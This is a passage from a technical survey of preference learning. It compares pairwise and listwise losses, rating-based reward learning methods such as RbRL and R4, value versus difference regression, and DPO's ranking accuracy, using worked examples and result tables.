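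On the drawer task, cutting the feedback to one list of three per round lowered the average success rate to 49% with the Plackett-Luce loss and 55% with split lists. Runs varied widely. With split lists, two of the five seeds never succeeded and another succeeded every time.

The pairwise loss also did better than a listwise one in most of Choi and colleagues' tests with LiRE. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh, whose theory favours longer rankings, got better results in practice by splitting them into pairs. However, Katkuri and colleagues also cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett-Luce model is less fragile than the Bradley-Terry model when preferences are nearly certain. In that situation, a small change in one preference can greatly change the model's predictions for others. For example, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the fitted gap between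 two trajectories' scores from 4.6 to 6.9.

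## Learning from ratings by comparing ranks

Raters can also order trajectories by rating them one at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good, instead of comparing them side by side. Any two trajectories with different ratings then form an ordered pair. If a hundred trajectories fall evenly into ten rating classes, a hundred ratings order 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs. The other 450 pairs remain unordered because both trajectories have the same rating.

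### Predicting the rating class

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat each rating as a class for the reward model to predict. Their method, RbRL, rescales the predicted returns of the rated segments to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into one interval per class. It sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many segments as the rater put in the class. If class i has the interval from B_i to B_{i+1}, the predicted chance that a segment with rescaled return R gets rating i is proportional to

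exp(−k (R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})),

where a larger k assumes a more consistent rater. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of the actual rating.

This loss depends on where a return falls within its interval as well as on the order. Suppose there are three classes with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and k is 30. A segment with a neutral rating adds 0.07 to the loss if its rescaled return is 0.5, but 0.54 if its return is 0.65, although both returns are in the right interval. The loss pulls returns towards the middle of the interval for every class except the lowest and highest. White and colleagues describe this pull as applying to all classes, but in their formula the R² terms cancel when the class probabilities are normalized, and what remains pulls the lowest class towards 0 and the highest towards 1. The loss therefore favours some rewards over others that also give the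 correct order, and Kharyal and colleagues show that the true reward may not minimize it.

### Comparing ranks instead

R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), the method that Kharyal and colleagues propose, uses only the order of the predicted returns. With n rating classes, numbered from 0 to n − 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw one trajectory from each class.
2. Compute the return of each under the learned reward.
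3. Rank these returns from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest.
4. Average the squared differences between the ranks and the ratings.

In the paper's example, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns have ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3, or about 0.67. A complete reversal would give a loss of 2.67. Each training step averages the loss over 64 such lists.

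For a single list, this loss L is Spearman's rank correlation on another scale, since the correlation equals 1 − 6L/(n² − 1). The correlation is 0.5 in the example.

#### Making ranks differentiable

Ranks, like a count of misordered pairs, stay constant between jumps, so gradient descent cannot use them directly. R4 replaces them with the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. Each possible ranking of n items is a point in n-dimensional space, and these points are the corners of a filled shape, which for three items is a flat hexagon. The method divides the returns by a smoothing strength ε and finds the point in the shape closest to the result. The coordinates of that point are the soft ranks.

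For the robot's trajectories A, B and C, with returns of 3, 1 and 0, a smoothing strength of 1 gives the exact ranks 2, 1 and 0. A strength of 2 gives approximate ranks of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, which are still in the right order.

Soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns, and they are exact whenever neighbouring returns are at least ε apart. But small changes in the returns don't change exact ranks, so the gradient is zero even if the order is wrong. In the example with ratings of 1, 2 and 0, the ranks are whole numbers, so the returns must be at least ε apart, and a small change to the reward leaves the loss at 0.67. R4 can correct the mistake only through other lists, in which the returns are closer together. Soft-TAC has a milder form of this problem, because its gradient on badly misordered pairs is tiny but never exactly zero.

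More smoothing reduces the problem but makes the ranks less accurate. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for soft versions of many operations, including sorting and rounding. It also implements a common compromise, which computes the loss with the exact operation and the gradient with the soft one. Kharyal and colleagues used a smoothing strength of 1 in their main experiments. On a double-pendulum balancing task, 83% of their runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

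Blondel and colleagues trained linear models on 21 datasets of rankings to test whether soft ranks improve on fitting a model's raw scores to the ranks. Adding soft ranks raised Spearman's correlation on 15 datasets, made little difference on four and lowered it on two.

### What the theorem adds

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is complete and minimal if the ratings contain no errors (so each rating class covers its own range of true returns), the reward class contains the true reward, and the ranking step returns exact ranks. Under these assumptions, a reward minimizes the loss exactly when it gives the higher-rated trajectory a higher return in every pair from different rating classes.

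A second theorem relaxes the third assumption. It allows every soft rank to differ from the exact rank by up to a tolerance t, provided that

t < (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2).

The limit is about 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The order-correct rewards are then exactly those with a loss of at most t².

This condition cannot hold for every reward. When two returns are equal, soft ranks put both trajectories halfway between two places, an error of 0.5, and nearly equal returns give nearly the same error. The theorem therefore covers only rewards that keep the returns far enough apart. A simpler guarantee does not need this condition. If a list contains a tied or misordered pair, the soft ranks of that pair alone contribute at least 1/(2n) to the loss. So if the loss on a list is below 1/(2n), or about 0.17 for three classes, the list is in the correct order. A correct order can still have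 a loss of almost 0.67 if the gaps between returns are very small.

The first theorem concerns the rewards that order every pair from different classes correctly. A count of misordered pairs is zero for the same rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that ranks are better than pairs. Soft-TAC, in the limit of infinite sharpness, would also have the same minimisers if it trained on these pairs. Using the squared rank error makes a difference only when no reward orders every pair correctly, because it changes the penalty for each mistake. With three classes, the squared rank error for a complete reversal is four times that for swapping two neighbours, while the count of misordered pairs is three times as large.

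The loss also doesn't determine the order within each class. If a hundred trajectories fall evenly into four classes, 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs share a class. A reward could put all 1,200 in the wrong order and still minimize the loss, though its Kendall's tau with the true order would be only 0.52. White and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in RbRL and suggest using comparisons afterwards to refine the order within classes.

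Ratings also show whether behaviour is good in absolute terms, which White and colleagues present as an advantage over comparisons. For example, a rater can call both trajectories bad. But neither loss preserves this information, because adding the same amount to every return leaves both losses unchanged.

### When ratings are noisy

Suppose raters give the same trajectory different ratings. Kharyal and colleagues show that its expected squared error is

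(rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings.

The variance doesn't depend on the reward, so training moves each trajectory's rank towards its average rating. R4 therefore learns the true order if better trajectories have higher average ratings, even when many individual ratings are wrong. The average ratings follow the true order, for example, if raters are equally likely to rate a trajectory one class too high or one class too low.

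Ranking by average rating can also contradict the majority's preference, as the Borda order can. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 3, every rater scores trajectory *a* as 2, while 60% score *b* as 3 and 40% score it as 0. The average for *b* is 1.8, so *a* ranks first, although most raters scored *b* higher. If the raters merge the two lowest classes, *a* averages 1 and *b* averages 1.2, so *b* ranks first. R4 allows raters to merge or add classes during training, and with noisy ratings this can change the order it learns.

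The derivation also leaves out the effect of drawing one trajectory from each class. If 50 trajectories have a rating of 0 and five have a rating of 3, R4 uses each of the five ten times as often as each of the 50. A mistaken rating in a small class therefore has more weight than it would in a plain average.

In a test on the double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class at random. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as RbRL did with 10%. But errors of this kind largely cancel in the average, so the test favours R4.

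### R4 against the earlier rating method

The first experiments trained rewards on fixed sets of rated trajectories, then trained agents on those rewards. A program assigned the ratings based on the environment's own reward. In a separate study, eight people rated video clips from one or both of two tasks, Reacher (159 clips) and Hopper (115 clips). Kharyal and colleagues then trained rewards on a random sample of 100 ratings for each person and task. The table shows the agents' average final returns under the environment's reward.

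| Ratings and task | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.04 |
| Simulated, double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Simulated, Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.07 |
| Human, Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Human, Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

Agents also learned significantly faster with R4 on the double pendulum (p = 0.002) and Half Cheetah (p = 0.02), as measured by the area under the learning curve. Each simulated result comes from only five runs.

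The results with human ratings are more convincing because those ratings were messy. Participants chose their own scales, with four to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. R4 still did nearly as well on Reacher with human ratings as with simulated ones.

### R4 against methods that use comparisons

Other experiments collected simulated feedback while the agent trained. They compared R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Average final returns over five runs were:

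| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 had significantly higher final returns than all four other methods on four of the six tasks. These tests appear to count episodes from the same run as independent observations. On Walker's walking task, R4 and QPA have standard deviations of 173 and 199. If these measure variation between runs, five runs per method would give a p-value of about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. The tests of learning speed are consistent with five observations per method. In those tests, R4 learns significantly faster than all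 four methods at the paper's corrected threshold only on the humanoid task, although the paper reports three such tasks in its text.

Kharyal and colleagues also measured how well the learned rewards ordered trajectories, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) between each learned reward and the environment's reward:

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
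| Cheetah, run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

R4 has the best score on two tasks, but on the cheetah task it scores below all three comparison methods, even though its agents had the highest returns there. This may be because the scores cover the trajectories from training. If each method was scored on its own agent's trajectories, a better agent may have produced more trajectories of similar quality, which are harder to order.

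### Whether a rating should count as one comparison

Every method in these experiments received the same number of ratings or comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a comparison requires a person to watch two trajectories, so the comparison methods would take more of a rater's time. White and colleagues measured the difference in a study with 20 participants, who gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. At those speeds, 100 ratings or 62 comparisons take about seven minutes.

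With equal budgets, however, ratings can provide more information than comparisons. A comparison provides at most one bit, while a rating on a scale with 16 classes can provide four. The simulated rater for the walking task began with 16 classes, with its lowest boundaries at returns of 10, 20 and 30 on a scale up to 1,000. A person would struggle to make such fine distinctions. White and colleagues measured rating speed with only two classes, and finer scales probably take longer to use. When one of them rated clips on scales with two to eight classes, agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight.

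Giving raters equal time with each method avoids having to decide how many comparisons one rating is worth. In White and colleagues' study, each person spent 30 minutes on ratings and 30 minutes on comparisons. Agents trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons on the Cheetah task, and at least as well on Swimmer, with seven participants per task. Participants found ratings less demanding but liked the two methods equally.

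None of these experiments isolates the effect of the rank loss, because the type of feedback changes too. R4 also chose its trajectories differently from the other methods, though removing those choices made little difference on two of three tasks. A cleaner test would train a pairwise loss on pairs made from the same ratings. Muslimani and colleagues did this with the human ratings from R4's study when they tested Soft-TAC. On Reacher, the return reported for R4 was lower than the one they got with Soft-TAC but higher than the one they got with the logistic loss. On Hopper, R4's return was about 40% higher than with either pairwise loss. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have trained their agents differently, but it shows no consistent advantage for the rank loss.

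### Fitting scores directly or as differences

Ratings are numbers, so a reward model could learn to predict them directly. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines this regression with predicting the rating class, with learned weights for the two objectives. In its tests on six tasks, the combination did better than either objective alone.

Developers often convert numerical scores into pairs, with mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse when this helps in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. In their setting, each prompt has several answers, each with a noisy score. Value regression fits the scores themselves, while value difference regression fits the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. The aim is to pick the best answer to each prompt, and regret is the reward lost by picking a worse one.

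The key assumption is that a score has two parts. The first depends on the prompt and the answer, and some function in the reward class can express it. The second depends only on the prompt and can take any form. For example, answers to easy prompts might all get high scores. The second part cannot affect which answer to a prompt is best, but it can mislead a model that fits the scores directly.

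Suppose each unit of padding lowers an answer's score by 1, and the second prompt is easier:

| Prompt | Units of padding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

A straight line fitted to these four scores has a slope of +0.6, so value regression learns to prefer padding. Within each prompt, the score falls by 1 per unit, so difference regression learns the right order. Using differences would also remove the effect of a strict rater who scores everything low, as long as the same rater scored both answers in each pair.

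Difference regression doesn't capture how answers to different prompts compare. If the goal is a total order over trajectories from several starting points, value regression may preserve that information.

The computation for difference regression grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than the number of pairs. This is because the squared error in the differences, averaged over all pairs, is proportional to the squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error.

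#### Bias against variance

Lee and colleagues bound each method's error in predicting differences between answers. When the reward class is finite, the bound for value regression includes a term for the part of the scores that the class cannot express, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. The bound for difference regression has no such term because the prompt's part of the score cancels out.

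With linear rewards, neither method is always better. Value regression can still be biased, but difference regression can have higher variance if the answers to each prompt rarely differ in the features that matter. Most differences then contain little information about the reward, so noise affects the fit more.

A simulation varied both problems, using 200 prompts with eight options each. There were two kinds of option, and most options for a given prompt were of the same kind. The table shows the regret of value regression minus the regret of difference regression, so a positive number means difference regression did better. The size of the prompt's effect is relative to a typical true value of 1.

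| Chance that an option is of the rarer kind | No prompt effect | Effect of 0.25 | Effect of 0.5 | Effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.249 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.125 |

When the chance is 0, no prompt has options of both kinds, so learning from differences cannot reveal which kind is better. Value regression can still learn this from scores across prompts. At a chance of 0.02, about 15% of prompts have both kinds, which is enough to shrink value regression's advantage in regret to only 0.004 when there is no prompt effect. With a large prompt effect, its regret is 0.249 higher than that of learning from differences. In this simulation, learning from differences is therefore safer as long as the important comparisons occur at all.

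Lee and colleagues also combined the two losses, choosing the weights by testing how well each combination predicted differences on held-out prompts. The combined loss performed close to the better method whenever both kinds of difference occurred. When only one kind occurred, it did worse than value regression, because the held-out data lacked the same kind of difference as the training data.

#### Tests with language models

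Lee and colleagues then collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Three existing reward models scored the answers, and linear models learned to predict these scores from the language model's internal representation of each answer. The training data covered 800 prompts, with between two and 512 scored answers for each. The linear models were then tested on picking the best of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts.

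With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. It had no such consistent advantage with fewer answers, which is more common when people provide the scores.

The last experiment used learned scores to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. Here the pairwise version used the logistic loss on preferences, which the theory doesn't cover. With a linear model, it solved 16 of 100 problems, compared with 15 for value regression. With a small neural network, it solved 13, compared with 10. Each figure comes from a single search run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

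## Whether language models trained on comparisons rank answers correctly

A developer can train a reward model on comparisons between answers and rank answers by its scores, or train the language model on the comparisons directly. Direct training produces no separate score, so any ranking has to come from the probabilities that the language model gives to answers. A correct ranking by reward model scores doesn't guarantee a correct ranking by language model probabilities, or vice versa.

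### Order consistency in reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to determine its score, so the reward model must infer scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can approach the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward changes smoothly with those features and there are enough labels.

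They argue, however, that developers need only the order. Their criterion, order consistency, requires

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

for any two different combinations of a prompt x and an answer y, where r̂ is the learned reward and r the true one. This is order-correctness, applied across prompts as well as within them. A reward that meets it picks the same best answer from any set as the true reward does.

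Since nobody observes the true reward, training can only maximize agreement with annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time on every pair, and more often when the true gap is larger. They then prove that close agreement with the annotators implies close agreement with the true order.

A simpler argument than theirs shows the connection. Suppose the learned order agrees with a fraction *a* of an unlimited number of new labels. Under the assumption, no order agrees with the labels more often than the true one, so at most 1 − *a* of the labels are wrong. The learned order is wrong on a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its error rate is at most 2(1 − *a*). Agreement of 95% guarantees that at least 90% of pairs are in the right order, but agreement of 75% guarantees only 50%. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, annotators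 were wrong on 5% to 38% of pairs, so the guarantee is weak or useless for much of that range.

### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler way to train for order consistency. They label each answer in a pair as a win or a loss, train an ordinary classifier to predict that label from the answer and its prompt, and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. The classifier takes one answer at a time, so any standard classification software will work.

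This method's weakness is that a win or a loss depends on the opponent. Suppose four answers have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. They compare the first with the second, and the third with the fourth, each ten times as often as they compare the second with the third. The second answer then wins 31% of its comparisons and the third wins 69%, so a classifier ranks the third above the second. The Bradley-Terry loss recovers all four scores from the same labels because it accounts for the opponent.

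Drawing every answer's opponents at random from the same pool removes the problem, because better answers then win more often. But if raters compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own pool. An average answer to an easy prompt and an average answer to a hard one both win about half the time, so the classifier learns how good an answer is relative to other answers to its prompt. This is enough to choose among answers to one prompt, but the definition also requires an order across prompts.

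Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs on six language models. An existing reward model supplied the labels, and each trained reward model then picked its highest-scoring answer out of 500 for each test prompt. The classifier generally picked better answers, and its lead grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The tests measured only the quality of the top choice, so a reward model could do well on them and still rank the other 499 answers badly.

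Both methods improved when the labelled pairs came from different prompts. Two answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes labelling mistakes more likely. In Sun and colleagues' Gaussian example, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 84.3% when the spread in quality is about three times as wide. The advantage of mixing prompts largely disappeared when the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst of ten answers. The simulated annotator scored every answer on one scale, whereas a person might struggle to compare a poem with an answer about tax.

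### Reward models that predict a rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on an ordered scale. If p_A(s) is the probability that answer A has rating s, the predicted chance of preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × (total probability that B has a rating below s).

Training maximizes this chance for the labelled pairs. In an earlier approach to ordinal feedback from 2025, raters supply the grades instead, for example by marking one answer "significantly better".

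Predicting a range of ratings for each answer can express disagreement about it, but the resulting preferences can form a cycle. Suppose answer A is equally likely to have a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B of 1, 6 or 8, and C of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, so sorting by average rating gives a tie.

On three benchmarks of human or automatic preferences, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% accuracy, and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 64.3%. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the three (68.3% to 63.9% and 66.7% to 66.1%) but much lower on the third (57.9% to 75.6%). The two started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Adding labels of good, normal or bad for individual answers raised the average by only 0.3 to 1 percentage point,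 depending on the model's size.

### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a reward model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, give a short derivation. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model. The reference model is normally the language model before preference training, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. If the model can represent any set of probabilities, the best policy is

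π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels when both answers have the same prompt. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) ),

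where σ is the logistic function. This is the ordinary pairwise logistic loss with β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, in place of a learned return.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 8%, and training changes these to 2% and 4%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The implicit rewards are in the right order because the preferred answer's probability rose and the rejected answer's fell, but the model is still twice as likely to give the rejected answer.

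Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculate how low the loss must go before the probabilities are in the right order too. Let c be the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred one under the reference model. The trained model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability exactly when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

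| Reference model's gap c in favour of the rejected answer | Loss needed for the right order |
|---|---|
| −10 (already in the right order) | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 |

Long answers can easily produce large gaps. If the preferred and rejected answers each have 250 tokens (words or parts of words), and the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 0.2 lower, the gap c is 50. Chen and colleagues observed that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

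### What Chen and colleagues measured in 2024

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. They also calculated the accuracy of an ideal policy that optimizes its objective perfectly, using the share α of raters who prefer the better answer. That policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the other by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). For example, if the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 1% and the other 8%, and 60% of raters prefer the better one, the multiplier at β = 0.1 is about 58, which makes the better answer more likely. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is only 2.25, so the other answer remains more likely even after perfect training.

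The next table gives results on one dataset, AlpacaFarm. The ideal figures are medians over a range of values of β.

| Model | Accuracy by total probability | Ideal | Accuracy by probability per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

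The shortfalls range from 19 to 59 percentage points. To see why, Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. In the run they describe in most detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily, but mainly because gaps widened on pairs already in the right order. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order.

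These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the training experiments used only one dataset. But the threshold formula applies to models of any size.

### Whether probability is the right thing to rank

One reply is that DPO is designed to rank answers by how much their probability increases relative to the reference model, not by raw probability. Even with a perfect reward, the best policy for the original objective still partly reflects the reference model's probabilities. Raw probability is also a poor guide to quality because it depends on length and wording. The one-word answer "Paris" can have a high probability, while any particular paragraph about Paris has a tiny one because the same content can be phrased in many ways. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which helps explain why accuracy by total probability was below 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the distinction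 but consider raw probabilities more important in practice because users receive answers drawn from the policy.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the order that DPO does target. They measure contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred answer higher odds against the other than the reference model does. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2e), where e is the expected DPO loss minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could reach. If e is 0.005, for example, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points.

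Some of the excess may remain however large the model is or however long it trains. Wills and colleagues measure this remainder by adding the log-odds of the preferences around three answers (a over b, b over c and c over a). The sum is zero for every set of three answers exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example with rates of 51%, 51% and 99%, the sum is 4.60, so the preferences don't fit that model, and DPO has the same trouble with them as a reward model does.

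#### A reversal with perfect Bradley-Terry labels

DPO can also fail to reproduce its own target order when a reward model would get it right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's.

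If raters compare the first and third answers far more often than the other pairs, DPO raises θ to fit the raters' preference for the first over the third. This pushes the second answer, which is the best, to the bottom of the ranking. If the other two pairs are equally frequent, this happens once raters compare the first and third about 3.65 times as often as each other pair. The expected reward then falls below that of the untrained model. Both failures occur even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would recover the right order from the same labels.

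A real language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer still affects others. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to loosen this constraint, and they report better agreement with held-out preferences.

#### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. In the experiments in *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on the test set. The lost probability must go to answers that nobody compared. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which the reference model gives only two acceptable answers, a and b, and training moves the policy to a third, much worse one. Suppose a and b start at 60% and 40% and end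 at 3% and 1%. The odds of a against b have doubled, so the loss is lower, but the model now gives the bad answer 96% of the time.

In recent measurements, DPO still changes the order of probabilities very little. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, ranked five answers to each test prompt by a model's log-probability per token and compared the result with a reward model's ranking. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, DPO raised the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings only from 0.439 to 0.448. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.042 after training, so the choice of starting model affected the correlation much more than training on comparisons did.

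### Listwise objectives for language models

Developers can train a language model on ranked lists by using implicit rewards in the Plackett-Luce loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the term with Z(x) cancels at every stage of the ranking, and that the loss reduces to ordinary DPO when the list has two items.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, place this loss in a broader framework. They treat the prompt as a search query, the answers as documents and the implicit rewards as relevance scores, so any loss from research on web search can train a language model. They class the Plackett-Luce loss among the less effective choices and recommend LiPO-λ, which weights the logistic loss for each pair by

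|G_i − G_j| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|.

Here τ is an answer's current rank under the model, and G = 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1. If the model correctly ranks three answers with labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair formed by the top two has about 3.7 times the weight of the pair formed by the bottom two. The Plackett-Luce loss instead puts more emphasis on the bottom of the ranking.

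Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from a language model with 770 million parameters. A larger model compared every pair. Each answer's label was its average predicted chance of winning, so the target was the Borda order. LiPO-λ clearly outperformed both forms of DPO on summaries and dialogue. But it uses the size of the labels as well as their order, so its advantage comes partly from extra information.

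#### The same lists with different losses

Haldar and colleagues tested pairwise and Plackett-Luce DPO with the same number of training steps. Five language models of different strength answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. They kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring answers. A list of five answers contains ten pairs, so the pairwise batches had ten pairs for each list in the Plackett-Luce batches. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over five runs.

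| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The Plackett-Luce loss improved the correlation by 0.005 to 0.014. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was about as large as its standard error. The gains from f-RPO, the method Haldar and colleagues propose, were much larger.

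f-RPO scores each answer separately instead of comparing differences. In the reverse-KL version, an answer with implicit reward r adds e^(−r) to the loss when it counts as preferred and r when it counts as rejected. Higher-ranked answers count as preferred more often. In a list of three, the middle answer has a weight of 1/3 as preferred and 2/9 as rejected, so its loss is lowest at r = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The loss also rises steeply if a preferred answer loses probability, which may explain why f-RPO changes the probabilities more than DPO does.

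An answer's target depends on its competitors, as with Sun and colleagues' classifier, because the same answer ranks higher in a weaker list. Haldar and colleagues prove that the best implicit rewards never reverse the true order if all answers to a prompt come independently from one distribution. They also show how small β must be for the policy's probabilities to keep that order. For each pair of neighbouring answers that the reference model has in the wrong order, β can be at most the gap in their implicit rewards divided by c, the reference model's gap. If the implicit rewards differ by 1 and c is 50, β can be at most 0.02, but their experiments used 0.1.

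### More answers or a better loss

Tang and Feng found a much larger difference between pairs and lists. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on rankings from a reward model, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the results. In three of the rows below, the training data gave the best two of five answers in order, so each ranking implies seven pairs. The "smoothed count" loss is based on Mallows-RMJ, a model of rankings. For a single pair, it is the sigmoid loss with more weight on prompts where preferences seem clearer. The sigmoid loss is half of Soft-TAC at a suitable sharpness.

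| Data and loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 62.4% |
| Top two of five, DPO on all implied pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 52.0% |
| Top two of five, Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 64.0% |
| One pair, smoothed count | 48.7% | 39.3% | 66.3% |
| Top two of five, smoothed count | 53.0% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

On the same rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss beat DPO on all implied pairs by 7 to 12 percentage points. But DPO did worse on all those pairs than on one pair, which suggests a problem with that training run or with the added pairs. The smoothed count did about as well with a single pair as the Plackett-Luce loss did with the top two of five. Its version for longer rankings is still a sum over pairs, with extra weight on the top one. The shape and weighting of the loss therefore seem to matter more than whether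 it treats the list as one observation. Adjusting for length removes most of the differences, so some of the higher win rates probably reflect longer answers. The poor result for DPO on all implied pairs remains after the adjustment.

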